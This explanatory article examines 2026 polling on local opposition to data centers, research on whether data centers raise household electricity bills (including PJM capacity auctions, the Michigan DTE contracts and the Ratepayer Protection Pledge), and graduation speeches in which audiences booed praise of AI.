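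Seventy-five percent of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans strongly or moderately opposed a data center. For a nuclear plant, the figures were 57%, 54% and 43%. Opposition to a data center was 18 to 20 points higher in every group. The parties differed more in how strongly they felt, with 56% of Democrats strongly opposed to a data center, compared with 39% of Republicans.

Opposition was highest in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%), followed by the East (68%) and the West (63%). The regional samples are small, so only the West's differences from the Midwest and the South are likely to be more than chance. Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education or income, or between cities and the countryside.

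In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22% of opponents mentioned quality of life in response to the same question, 20% their living costs and 14% a negative view of AI in general. Gallup's quality-of-life category included traffic, population growth and a preference for other uses of the land. Supporters mostly talked about the economy, and 55% mentioned jobs.

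Cooling contributes to both the water use and the noise of data centers. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centers evaporate water to remove it. Cooling fans and backup generators make much of the noise. Residents can object to the water use or the noise without having an opinion about chatbots.

Water seems to matter more to people than noise does. *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes a June survey of about 3,200 adults in which the most common words in opponents' explanations were "water", "resources" and "environment". "Water" and "power" were the leading words among both Democrats and Republicans, while "noise" was much less common. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that public comments at hundreds of local government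 meetings were also mostly about water and power, and that 90% of them opposed new projects. That percentage covers only people who chose to comment, so it is a poor guide to opinion in the community as a whole.

Energy costs move to the top when pollsters supply a list of concerns, though a list reminds people of worries they might not have mentioned themselves. In Navigator's September poll, 44% of people chose high energy use and rising utility costs, 38% chose scarce water and 24% chose secrecy and the lack of a local say. Gallup's other results suggest that opposition is more closely tied to worry about the environment than to worry about energy. Among adults worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who were not worried. For worry about the supply and price of energy, the figures were 73% and 65%. These polls don't show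 whether data centers actually raise household bills, and people may fear an increase that never comes.

### Why Milltown Partners found less opposition

Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs, found much less opposition. In its survey of 6,872 registered voters, 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Milltown conducted the survey from May 10 to 20. Heatmap Pro's survey, which found 71% opposed, also covered registered voters and ran from May 15 to 28, according to Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*. Neither the dates nor the population can explain the 37-point gap in opposition.

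Some of the difference between the polls probably comes from the answers they offered. Milltown's two figures leave 28% of voters on neither side, while Gallup offered no middle answer and recorded only 3% with no opinion. The table compares surveys on this point. Its POLITICO figures are from July, as reported by BTW Media. Its August figures are from ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), which describes a poll by the research firm Public First.

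| Survey in 2026 | Where the data center would be | Oppose | Support | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | In your area | 71% | 27% | 3% |
| Change Research, April | In your local area | 65% | 25–26% | About 10% |
| Annenberg, June–July | In your area | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| ITIF, August | In your community | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| POLITICO, July | Within three miles | 41% | 24% | 35% |
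| Milltown Partners, May | Near your home | 34% | 38% | 28% |

A middle answer can't fully explain why the polls differ. Even if all of Milltown's uncommitted voters had leaned against data centers, opposition would have reached only 62%. Milltown is also the only pollster in the table that found more supporters than opponents, though POLITICO had found the same in January, with 37% in support and 28% opposed.

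Milltown asked about data centers near people's homes, which should have raised the level of opposition it found. In April, Change Research found that 53% of voters opposed building data centers across the country, 65% opposed building them in their local area, and 73% to 74% opposed building them on property near their own homes. Yet Milltown found low opposition. Its result looks more like the national one in Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026), in which 43% supported building data centers in the United States and 34% opposed it.

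Sampling methods may explain some of the remaining difference. Milltown recruited from online panels, whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology. Heatmap Pro used text messages linking to a web survey, a method that may attract people with strong opinions. Gallup and Annenberg, which drew their samples at random, both found clear majorities opposed, so the higher figures are more credible. But Change Research also polled online and found 65% opposed, so an online sample doesn't always produce a low figure. The wording of Milltown's question could also account for part of the gap, but Axios doesn't quote it.

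Milltown also interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, where companies are building data centers. Weighting normally corrects for the extra interviews but makes the results somewhat less precise. Milltown's stated margin of error is 3 points, about what a simple random sample of 1,100 people would have. That margin is far too small for chance to explain the difference from Heatmap Pro.

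The same voters who narrowly favored a data center near home supported a moratorium on new ones by 49% to 16%. Since only 34% opposed a local data center, at least 15% of all voters wanted a moratorium without opposing a data center near them. Holding both views is reasonable, since a voter may want answers about water and costs before construction goes ahead.

Others may not have connected the two questions. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) reported that some respondents to their national YouGov survey did not realize that a county, state or national ban would stop a data center in their own county. Heatmap Pro found that 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans backed a national halt. That result is much closer to Milltown's than Heatmap Pro's result on local data centers is.

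### Anger at AI or at the buildings

Milltown concluded that the backlash was about more than data centers. Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove (2026) more bluntly in Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, "What they oppose is AI." On this view, data centers stand in for AI as a whole because people can ask a county board to reject a building but can't vote on a chatbot. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* similarly calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for debates about the future.

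The competing explanation is that people object to data centers because the buildings use local water, cost residents money and make noise. If so, opposition should be strongest in the places affected and shrink when a developer fixes these problems, and what the computers do should hardly matter. If data centers are a stand-in for AI, opposition should depend on people's views of AI wherever they live, and a quieter building with its own water supply should be almost as unpopular as any other.

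The best-known evidence for the stand-in explanation is Milltown's finding that only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. The share who live near one may be higher. Pew Research Center (2026) calculated that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, so many people either don't know one is nearby or don't consider five miles near. Bove also reports that 8% of all Americans are sure they live near one. If both 8% figures are right, opponents are as likely as anyone else to know of a data center near them, and Milltown's finding is not evidence about their motives. The finding also leaves out people who are fighting a data center that has been proposed but not built.

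A better test of the explanation based on local costs is to compare people who live near data centers with people who don't. Pew did this and found little difference in opinion, Bove reports, which counts against that explanation. Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, found a larger difference when it looked at disputed projects. Rural voters in counties with these disputes viewed data centers unfavorably by 46% to 34%, while voters nationwide viewed them favorably by 39% to 35%. People may object more to a proposed data center than to an existing one they have stopped noticing. Opposition has also spread well beyond the places with the most data centers. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters were comfortable with a new data center in their community, but opinion has since soured even far from the dense cluster outside Washington, The Spokesman-Review reports.

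Views of AI help predict who opposes data centers. Milltown found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies were a stronger indicator of opposition than living near a data center, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) also shows that opposition is much greater among people who think AI is bad for society. But when Public First made people choose between different kinds of data center, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs.

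Annenberg's results don't fit well with the idea that people oppose data centers as a stand-in for AI. Heavy users of AI were the least pessimistic about it, yet 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers. If anger at AI were the main cause of the opposition, the gap should have been wider.

Two polls also tested whether opinion of data centers depends on their connection to AI. In the ITIF poll, support for building more data centers in America exceeded opposition by 18 points when they were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but trailed it by 2 points when they were for training AI models. The purpose therefore matters, although some people may have assumed that an AI data center would use more water and power. Change Research left AI out of its description of data centers for some voters. Opposition to building them nationally was 51% without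 the mention of AI and 55% with it, and the difference was minimal for local projects. By April, though, many people probably thought of AI even when the question didn't mention it.

Changing the source of electricity had about twice the effect that changing the purpose had in the ITIF poll. Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026) reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by 16 points when data centers ran on fossil fuels, while supporters led by 25 points when they ran on clean energy, a swing of 41 points. Climate Power has an interest in that result, and "clean energy" is an appealing phrase in any question. The Rainey Center, a policy research group, found that 42% of voters became more supportive when they heard about upgrades to the electricity grid.

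Comparisons of data centers with other projects give conflicting results, possibly because opinion changed from one to the next. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of project for a Harvard study, described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, warehouses 0.61, car factories 0.57 and petrochemical plants 0.37. The expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judged data centers much like other big industrial projects.

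By August 2026, an ITIF poll had found that supporters of a local warehouse outnumbered opponents by 21 points, while opponents of a data center outnumbered supporters by 20. The University of Virginia institute then ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. The experiment can't fully separate views of AI from concerns about the building itself, because a data center differs from a landfill in more ways than its connection with AI. A cleaner experiment would describe one building with fixed water use, noise and power costs, and vary only whether its computers ran AI or stored bank records. It would then keep the purpose fixed and vary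 the other three.

The present evidence suggests that local burdens explain the growth in opposition in 2026 better than dislike of AI does. Annenberg found no matching change in views of AI, while Public First found that more Americans had come to see data centers as a drain on resources. Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition and helps explain why a data center is so much less popular than a warehouse. The same person could object for both reasons. In the Virginia institute's June survey, nearly 80% of both supporters and opponents considered all five listed factors, including AI development, local resources and quality of life.

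The institute also asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Someone who wants to stop AI has little reason to accept $10,000, so the answers suggest that most of these people were weighing local drawbacks and that a minority had objections that money couldn't overcome. But the rebate was hypothetical, so people could name any amount without turning down real money.

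## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

The Journal wrote that data centers had "exacerbated" jumps in energy prices, according to the full text in the Greek newspaper To Vima. The wording is careful, because data centers can make a price rise worse without being its main cause.

The evidence that data centers raise household electricity bills is strongest in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, where their expected demand has pushed up a charge that nearly every customer pays. Nationally, most studies of household prices up to 2024 or 2025 found a small increase or none, and one found a decrease, but projections for 2030 are less favorable to households.

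### How a new customer changes other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers the cost of generating power, carrying it over long distances on high-voltage transmission lines, and delivering it on local lines. In some regions customers also pay for capacity, which is payments to power plants for being available when demand is high, whether or not they run. On the grid that PJM Interconnection operates in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., energy makes up 71.5% of wholesale power costs in 2026, transmission 13.8% and capacity 13%, according to Penn State's Institute of Energy and the Environment.

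A data center can raise the wholesale price of energy by using a lot of it. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first and turn to more expensive ones until supply matches demand. The most expensive plant they need usually sets the price that all the plants receive. When a large new customer makes operators run more expensive plants, everyone who buys in the market pays more. Owners of the cheaper plants also earn more, though their costs haven't changed. *Processing Power*, a 2026 working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that roughly half of the extra money data centers bring to generators is this kind of transfer from buyers to plant owners.

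Grid operators buy capacity for the demand they expect, often years ahead. If forecast demand grows faster than companies can build power plants, capacity prices can rise, and existing customers may pay more before any new data center opens.

The data center may also need new transmission lines and substations. The utility builds them and then asks a state or federal regulator to let it recover the cost from customers, plus a return for its investors. Regulators decide how to divide the cost among households, businesses and large industrial users.

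How the cost of grid upgrades is divided can matter as much as the cost itself. If, for example, upgrades cost $300 million a year and a million households cover half of that, each household pays $150 a year. If the data center covers the full cost, households pay nothing toward the upgrades, but their bills could still rise. If the data center's demand adds half a cent per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to the wholesale price, a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year pays another $50 a year.

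Large customers can also lower bills, because much of a utility's spending is on lines and plants that cost about the same however heavily people use them. A new customer lowers the average cost of electricity when the extra units cost less to supply than the current average. If a utility sells 100 units at an average cost of 15 cents and supplies 10 more at 10 cents, the average falls to about 14.5 cents. If the extra units cost 20 cents, it rises to about 15.5 cents. A data center is therefore more likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, and to raise them where the utility has to build expensive new equipment.

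### What studies of past prices found

Household electricity prices rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory update reported by the trade news site Utility Dive (2026). After inflation, the average price for all customers, including businesses, rose only 3% over the same period. Most of that increase came in the last year, when the inflation-adjusted price rose 2.6%.

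Some of the steepest increases in electricity prices had little to do with data centers. California's average price rose nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). In Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, prices rose by about the national average. This comparison doesn't rule out an effect from data centers, since companies may build them in states where they expect power to stay cheap.

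Watten and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by using a map of the interstate highways that the government planned in 1947. Fiber-optic cables, which data centers need, tend to follow those highways, so a state with more planned highway should have attracted more data centers for reasons unrelated to its electricity prices. After adjusting for population and economic output, they found that each 10% increase in data center capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%. They calculate that data centers lowered the average household's price by 6% between 2019 and 2024.

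The 6% figure is probably too high. It is based on data from 2015 to 2024, while the estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and implies a decrease of about 3%. The length of the planned highways never changes, so the main estimate compares different states in the same region instead of following each state over time. If a state with many highways has cheap power for some older reason, this method wrongly attributes the low prices to data centers. When the researchers followed each state over time, without using the highways, the decrease was less than a tenth as large. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. The researchers warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

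Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found that data centers raised household electricity prices slightly. They studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them, and estimated what prices would have been without the data centers that opened or expanded between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist 2026) reports that these new and expanded centers raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or 0.17 cents per kWh. That was about 4% of the total increase in household prices, which implies that other causes added about 4 cents per kWh. Industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour because of the data centers, about 15% of their total increase.

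The same study found no discernible increase from the big technology companies' own data centers. It linked the increases to colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. One of the researchers, Serguei Netessine, was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, though Harvard says none of the companies discussed paid for the research.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a larger estimate. Using utility data from 2010 through 2024, they found that data centers had raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The effect was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, while customer-owned cooperatives had no increase. It was also larger in states that have deregulated power generation, possibly because utilities that buy more of their power on the open market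 pass on higher wholesale prices more directly.

Rutgers University's New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared household electricity bills in ZIP codes that had gained a data center with bills in ZIP codes that hadn't, across 24 states from 2014 through 2024. It found no robust increase. The comparison could easily miss a real increase, because a utility usually charges the same rates throughout its territory. If a data center raises those rates, households in neighboring ZIP codes pay more too, and the difference in bills stays near zero.

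The table shows the four results as monthly amounts for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month. That household would pay about $183 a month at the national average price for July 2026, which EconoTimes gives as 18.31 cents per kWh. The amounts are rough because the studies cover different years and places.

| Study | Places and years | Effect on household prices | Approximate monthly amount |
|---|---|---|---|
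| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2019–2024 | −3% to −6% | −$5 to −$11 |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | ZIP codes in 24 states, 2014–2024 | No clear increase | About $0 |
| Harvard and Penn, as Nordqvist reports | 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | +0.17 cents per kWh | +$1.70 |
| MIT, as EconoTimes reports | US utilities, 2010–2024 | +2.1% | +$4 |

Averages like these can hide large differences between households. A study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

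### The jump in PJM's capacity prices

Three of the four studies stop in 2024, so they miss the period with the strongest evidence that data centers cost other customers money. PJM normally auctions capacity about three years ahead. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next. Prices in the last three auctions were between $325 and $333.44, and would have been higher without temporary price caps.

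If a household draws 2 kilowatts when demand on the whole grid is highest, its share of the capacity cost would be about $21 a year at the $28.92 price and about $237 at the $325 price. Actual bills depend on the state and the utility, and some utilities own enough power plants to cover much of their customers' need.

Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates that data centers account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, or 38%, Utility Dive reports. Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) explains that customers across the region will ultimately pay these costs. For the illustrative household, 38% of the $237 is about $90 a year.

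Most of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. In the previous auction, in December 2025, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, about $6.2 billion of it for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Developers often cancel projects, and some propose the same one in several places before choosing a site, so households could pay to reserve power for data centers that never open.

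Slow construction of power plants is also to blame. New Jersey's report says investors have been reluctant to build because nobody knows how much demand data centers will add and because PJM keeps considering major changes to its capacity market. Data centers also aren't responsible for every increase in the region. The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose 54% in 2025, to $67 billion, according to Utility Dive, but that total includes fuel and other costs that change for many reasons.

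Energy prices have risen too. Kay and colleagues modeled the hourly operation of power plants in 23 regional markets and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025 and by 15% in northern Virginia. Because regions trade electricity, prices also rose in places with few data centers. Wholesale energy is only part of a household's bill. If it made up 40%, for example, a 6.9% increase would add about 2.8% to the bill, close to MIT's estimate.

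Data centers can also overload nearby power lines, which forces grid operators to use more expensive plants elsewhere. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* cites a University of Southern California study that found the cost of this congestion rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour (0.23 cents per kWh) in the year after the first data center opened at a point on the grid. This increase applies only to the local wholesale price.

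### What could happen by 2030

The largest increase in any of these studies is a projection for Texas. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, added 371 announced data center projects to a model of the Texas grid in 2030. Together the projects would need 38.9 gigawatts, while existing demand in the model varies between 35 and 85 gigawatts over two weeks in summer. The researchers then used the model to find the cheapest combination of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines to supply the projects.

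With the weather of 2023, household prices rose by 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October, which would add $16.40 a month to the bill of a household using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 1.12 cents of the increase, and new transmission lines caused the other 0.52 cents. With other years' weather, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

The new lines would cost $2.72 billion a year, of which data centers would pay about $0.82 billion. If Texas left data centers out of the formula that divides the cost, the increase for households would be 1.87 cents. If data centers paid for all the lines, households would still pay the 1.12 cents that comes from wholesale prices. Building gas plants beside the data centers would protect households more, reducing the whole increase to 0.92 cents.

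Zhou and colleagues present these results as a scenario, not a forecast of actual bills. Developers won't build every project they have announced, and the model leaves out the winter. But fewer data centers would not necessarily eliminate the increase. With half the announced demand, the wholesale part was still 0.71 cents.

A more familiar forecast is that bills will rise 8% nationwide by 2030. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal cited it in a December 2025 letter to technology executives, according to *Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills* (Rinehart 2026), which argues that data centers are poor scapegoats for high bills. The 8% includes the effect of cryptocurrency miners, so the forecast attributes a smaller increase to data centers alone.

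### The Oracle and OpenAI data center in Michigan

The Journal cited a data center in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan, as an example of a dispute over power costs. Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital announced the project on October 30, 2025. It would need up to 1,383 megawatts of power. DTE Electric, the local utility, then asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two special contracts for supplying it.

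DTE wanted a quick decision without a contested case, in which outside parties can present evidence and question witnesses. Fox 2 Detroit's *DTE gets approval for data center in Saline Township* reports that Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected to the fast track. The commission received more than 5,000 online comments, and over 800 people attended a virtual hearing, according to *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (Mathews, 2025).

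The Journal quoted one of the commenters, Ndubisi Okoye, a muralist and advertising creative director in Detroit. "We do not want any data centers, especially in Michigan," Okoye wrote, adding, "Do not bring that here ever!" The Journal presented Okoye as one of thousands of people with concerns about data center costs, but neither line it quoted is about costs. In an interview with the paper, Okoye gave the environment and the threat to an artist's work as reasons. The large number of comments in a case about electricity contracts therefore doesn't prove that all the writers were worried about their bills.

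The Michigan Public Service Commission approved DTE Electric's energy contracts for a data center on December 18, 2025, with conditions. The commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) compares the contracts' terms with DTE's standard terms for large customers.

| Term | Standard | Saline Township data center |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length of contract | 5 years | 19 years |
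| Minimum payment, as a share of contracted demand | 50–60% | 80% |
| Payment for closing early | None specified | Up to 10 years of minimum payments |

The minimum payment protects other customers if the data center uses less electricity than planned, because the operator must still pay for at least 80% of the planned load, or 1,106 megawatts. The operator will also pay for 1,383 megawatts of batteries or other energy storage. If the operator doesn't pay what it owes, DTE must absorb the loss instead of passing it on to other customers. In an emergency, DTE must cut the data center's power before anyone else's.

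By DTE's own calculation, the project would bring its other customers a net benefit of about $300 million, because the data center would help pay for the existing grid. Watten and colleagues describe the same cost-sharing effect. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, accepted that the contracts would benefit other customers and pointed to the collateral that the technology companies must provide. "The contract doesn't assume the customer will stay financially solvent," Scripps said, according to Energy Connects' *Oracle and OpenAI Win Michigan Approval to Power New Data Center* (2025).

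Critics could not fully check the calculation because DTE redacted much of the contracts. Planet Detroit (2025) reports that the commission saw the redacted parts, but residents and some lawmakers wanted a contested-case hearing to test whether other customers might have to pay for equipment the data center no longer needed. The commission refused, saying the contracts would not raise anyone else's costs, which is Michigan's legal condition for skipping such a hearing. This reasoning is legally conventional but unsatisfying, because the critics wanted the hearing to test that conclusion.

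Earthjustice's *Advocates Disappointed by Michigan PSC Decision to Fast-Track Opaque DTE Deal* says that the commission left the project's possible effects on bills to future proceedings. Those will include reviews of DTE's plans for new power plants and renewable energy, for which the commission ordered comparisons with and without the data center.

Fortune reported that construction had begun by May 2026. The contracts protect well against the customer leaving or using too little power. They offer less protection against higher regional prices, which the commission can't control through a contract with one customer.

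### The technology companies' promise

On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House at President Trump's urging. A ratepayer is a household or business that pays a utility's regulated prices. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists the signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

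According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation and electricity that their data centers need, and to pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. They promised to invest in local communities and work with grid operators on reliability. The proclamation describes these commitments as a guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs.

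No one is responsible for enforcing that guarantee. The proclamation creates no penalties and requires no reports on what happens to bills. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* calls the pledge nonbinding and notes that utilities and regulators will have to put it into effect. A company that breaks the pledge risks bad publicity. The Michigan contracts, which predate the pledge by more than two months, are an example of an enforceable version, since a company that breaks one owes money.

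In July, the president announced a large expansion of the pledge. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) counts more than 200 additional utilities, developers, cooperatives and states. Twyman reports in *Trump, GOP governors pledge ratepayer protections from data centers* that the new signatories included Republican governors and legislators. By October, the White House counted more than 300 organizations. Adding developers could matter because the Harvard and Penn study found price increases from colocation centers but not from the large technology companies that signed first. The utilities could matter more because they write the contracts, though they still need their regulators' approval.

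Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep the promise in PJM's region under the current rules. PJM buys capacity for data centers and households in the same auction, so when data centers push up the price, everyone pays it. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold separate auctions with 15-year contracts, so their demand would no longer affect other customers' prices. In July, PJM's board was preparing a one-time auction to cover an expected shortage of about 6.8 gigawatts, but it had not adopted Bowring's plan.

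The word "buy" is another weak point, because a technology company that buys electricity from an existing plant may leave less for everyone else and push up the wholesale price, even if it pays its own bill in full. Paying for a new plant adds to the supply. The proclamation refers to "new generation resources and electricity", which leaves it unclear whether all the electricity must come from new plants. A stricter pledge would require each company to add enough supply to meet its data center's demand, in the same region and by the time the data center opens.

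Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, was not among the first seven signatories but has made its own promise. It says it will pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and also cover any increases in consumer prices that the centers cause, EconoTimes reports. To keep that promise, the company would have to estimate what prices would have been without its data centers, and the studies of past prices disagree on whether data centers raised or lowered them.

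## Booed graduation speeches and the fear for jobs

The Journal report opened with graduates of the University of Arizona booing Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011. Clips of similar scenes spread in May 2026, and many reporters took them as a sign that students feared for their jobs. Most of the booing seems to have been about AI, but surveys are a better guide to what young people think. Hiring for office jobs has weakened, especially for beginners, though nobody has shown how much of this AI has caused.

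### Three speeches in eight days

Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the property developer Tavistock, spoke at the University of Central Florida (UCF) on the evening of May 8. She was addressing graduates in the arts, humanities, communication and media, according to Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her*. The speech went smoothly at first. Knight News, a student news site, reports that Caulfield talked about the career of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and praised the arts as good for human health. She then said that change could be daunting and that "the rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution". The audience booed, and one student yelled, "AI sucks!"

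Caulfield laughed, said "OK, I struck a chord" and asked to finish. The audience applauded loudly when Caulfield then said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years earlier. Caulfield took this to mean that the audience was split, The Blaze reports, but they booed again when the speech turned to AI "in the palm of our hands". The audience was probably less divided than Caulfield thought, since cheering for life before AI and booing its arrival express the same opinion.

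*She Praised AI in Her Graduation Speech* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Caulfield also argued that AI would create new opportunities and industries. Graduates who spoke to Knight News were unconvinced. Don Strouble, who was going into journalism, said AI had compromised the career path of that night's graduates. He also mentioned the environment and people living near data centers. Jason Gansham said the audience was about to apply for the entry-level jobs that AI was eliminating. Students also named jobs as their main concern in ClickOrlando's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026).

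On May 9, Scott Borchetta, the founder of the record company Big Machine, spoke at Middle Tennessee State University. He had given $15 million to the university, according to Moneywise, and its media college bears his name. The radio station 92.9 NIN reports that he took a "tough love" approach and told students that some of what they had learned early in college might already be obsolete. He then said that streaming had rewritten the economics of the music business, social media had rewritten how people discovered music, and "AI is rewriting production as we sit here".

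The graduates booed that last line. Borchetta replied, "I know it. Deal with it," and called AI a tool. When the booing continued, he added, "Then do something about it," according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), an NPR story.

Schmidt spoke in Tucson on May 15, at a ceremony that usually draws more than 30,000 guests, according to the University of Arizona. The speech included some criticism of Schmidt's own industry. "The same tools that connect us also isolate us," Schmidt said, according to Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech*. The booing grew louder when Schmidt compared AI with earlier technological revolutions. Schmidt said the AI transformation would be "larger, faster and more consequential than what came before", according to the Journal's account, reprinted by To Vima.

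"I can hear you," Schmidt told the graduates, and listed what he thought they feared, including that "the jobs are evaporating". He called the fears rational, but said that AI would certainly shape the world and that the only question was whether the graduates would have shaped AI. They booed again. Aftermath quotes him advising anyone offered a seat on a rocket ship to get on without asking which seat. "The rocket ship is here," he said, and the first step was to "find a way to say yes".

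Schmidt acknowledged the fear for jobs more directly than Caulfield or Borchetta did, but he was still booed. All three presented AI's arrival as settled and left the graduates to adapt. That may have annoyed people as much as any particular claim about the technology.

### What else the audiences had against the speakers

Before Schmidt spoke about AI in Tucson, some people had already planned to boo him. Michelle Ritter, his former girlfriend and business partner, had filed a lawsuit in November 2025 alleging sexual assault and harassment. Schmidt denies the allegations, which his attorney has called "false and defamatory". A judge sent the case to arbitration in March. Shortly before the ceremony, the Arizona Daily Star reported that student groups planned to hand out flyers about the lawsuit and had asked people to turn their backs on Schmidt, boo, or both. More than 1,260 people had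 signed a petition to cancel the speech. The objections described beforehand in the student newspaper, The Daily Wildcat, were also about Schmidt's personal conduct.

The boos grew louder at particular lines about AI, which suggests that AI mattered too. But people who came ready to boo would not have needed much reason to, and a recording can't show which of them were thinking of the lawsuit. Schmidt's speech is the weakest evidence of anger about AI among the three, yet the Journal used it as its opening example and did not mention the lawsuit.

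Caulfield's speech is the strongest evidence that audiences were booing AI. The audience listened quietly to the praise of Bezos and the arts, booed the sentence about AI, and cheered the one about life without it. A dislike of real estate executives or long speeches would not produce that pattern. The booing in Tennessee began before Borchetta's blunt reply, though the reply may have prolonged it.

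The graduates in Tennessee probably weren't copying the ones in Florida. Gizmodo reports that Borchetta spoke the day after Caulfield, before the clip of Caulfield's speech went viral. By the time Schmidt spoke a week later, many in the audience could have seen the clip.

A fourth ceremony shows how easily different complaints about AI can be confused. At Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, graduates heard the wrong names as they crossed the stage, and some never heard their own. The crowd booed loudly when the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, explained that a new AI system was reading the names. Whatever those graduates thought about AI's effect on jobs, they had a complaint about the system that had just spoiled their ceremony. The college blamed technical problems and apologized, according to Michigan Public.

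### Speeches that went well

Schlott (2026) reports in *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, a New York Post column, that at least 25 graduating classes heard about AI that season, with some speakers booed for praising it and others cheered for attacking it. The comedian Ronny Chieng drew loud applause at Harvard's Class Day for telling students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI", according to General (2026) in *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard*.

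On May 2, six days before Caulfield's speech, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told graduates of Grand Valley State University in Michigan that they all had AI, meaning "actual intelligence". They applauded, according to PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again*. Like Chieng, but more gently, Wozniak sided with the students against AI, so the applause doesn't show that they liked the technology.

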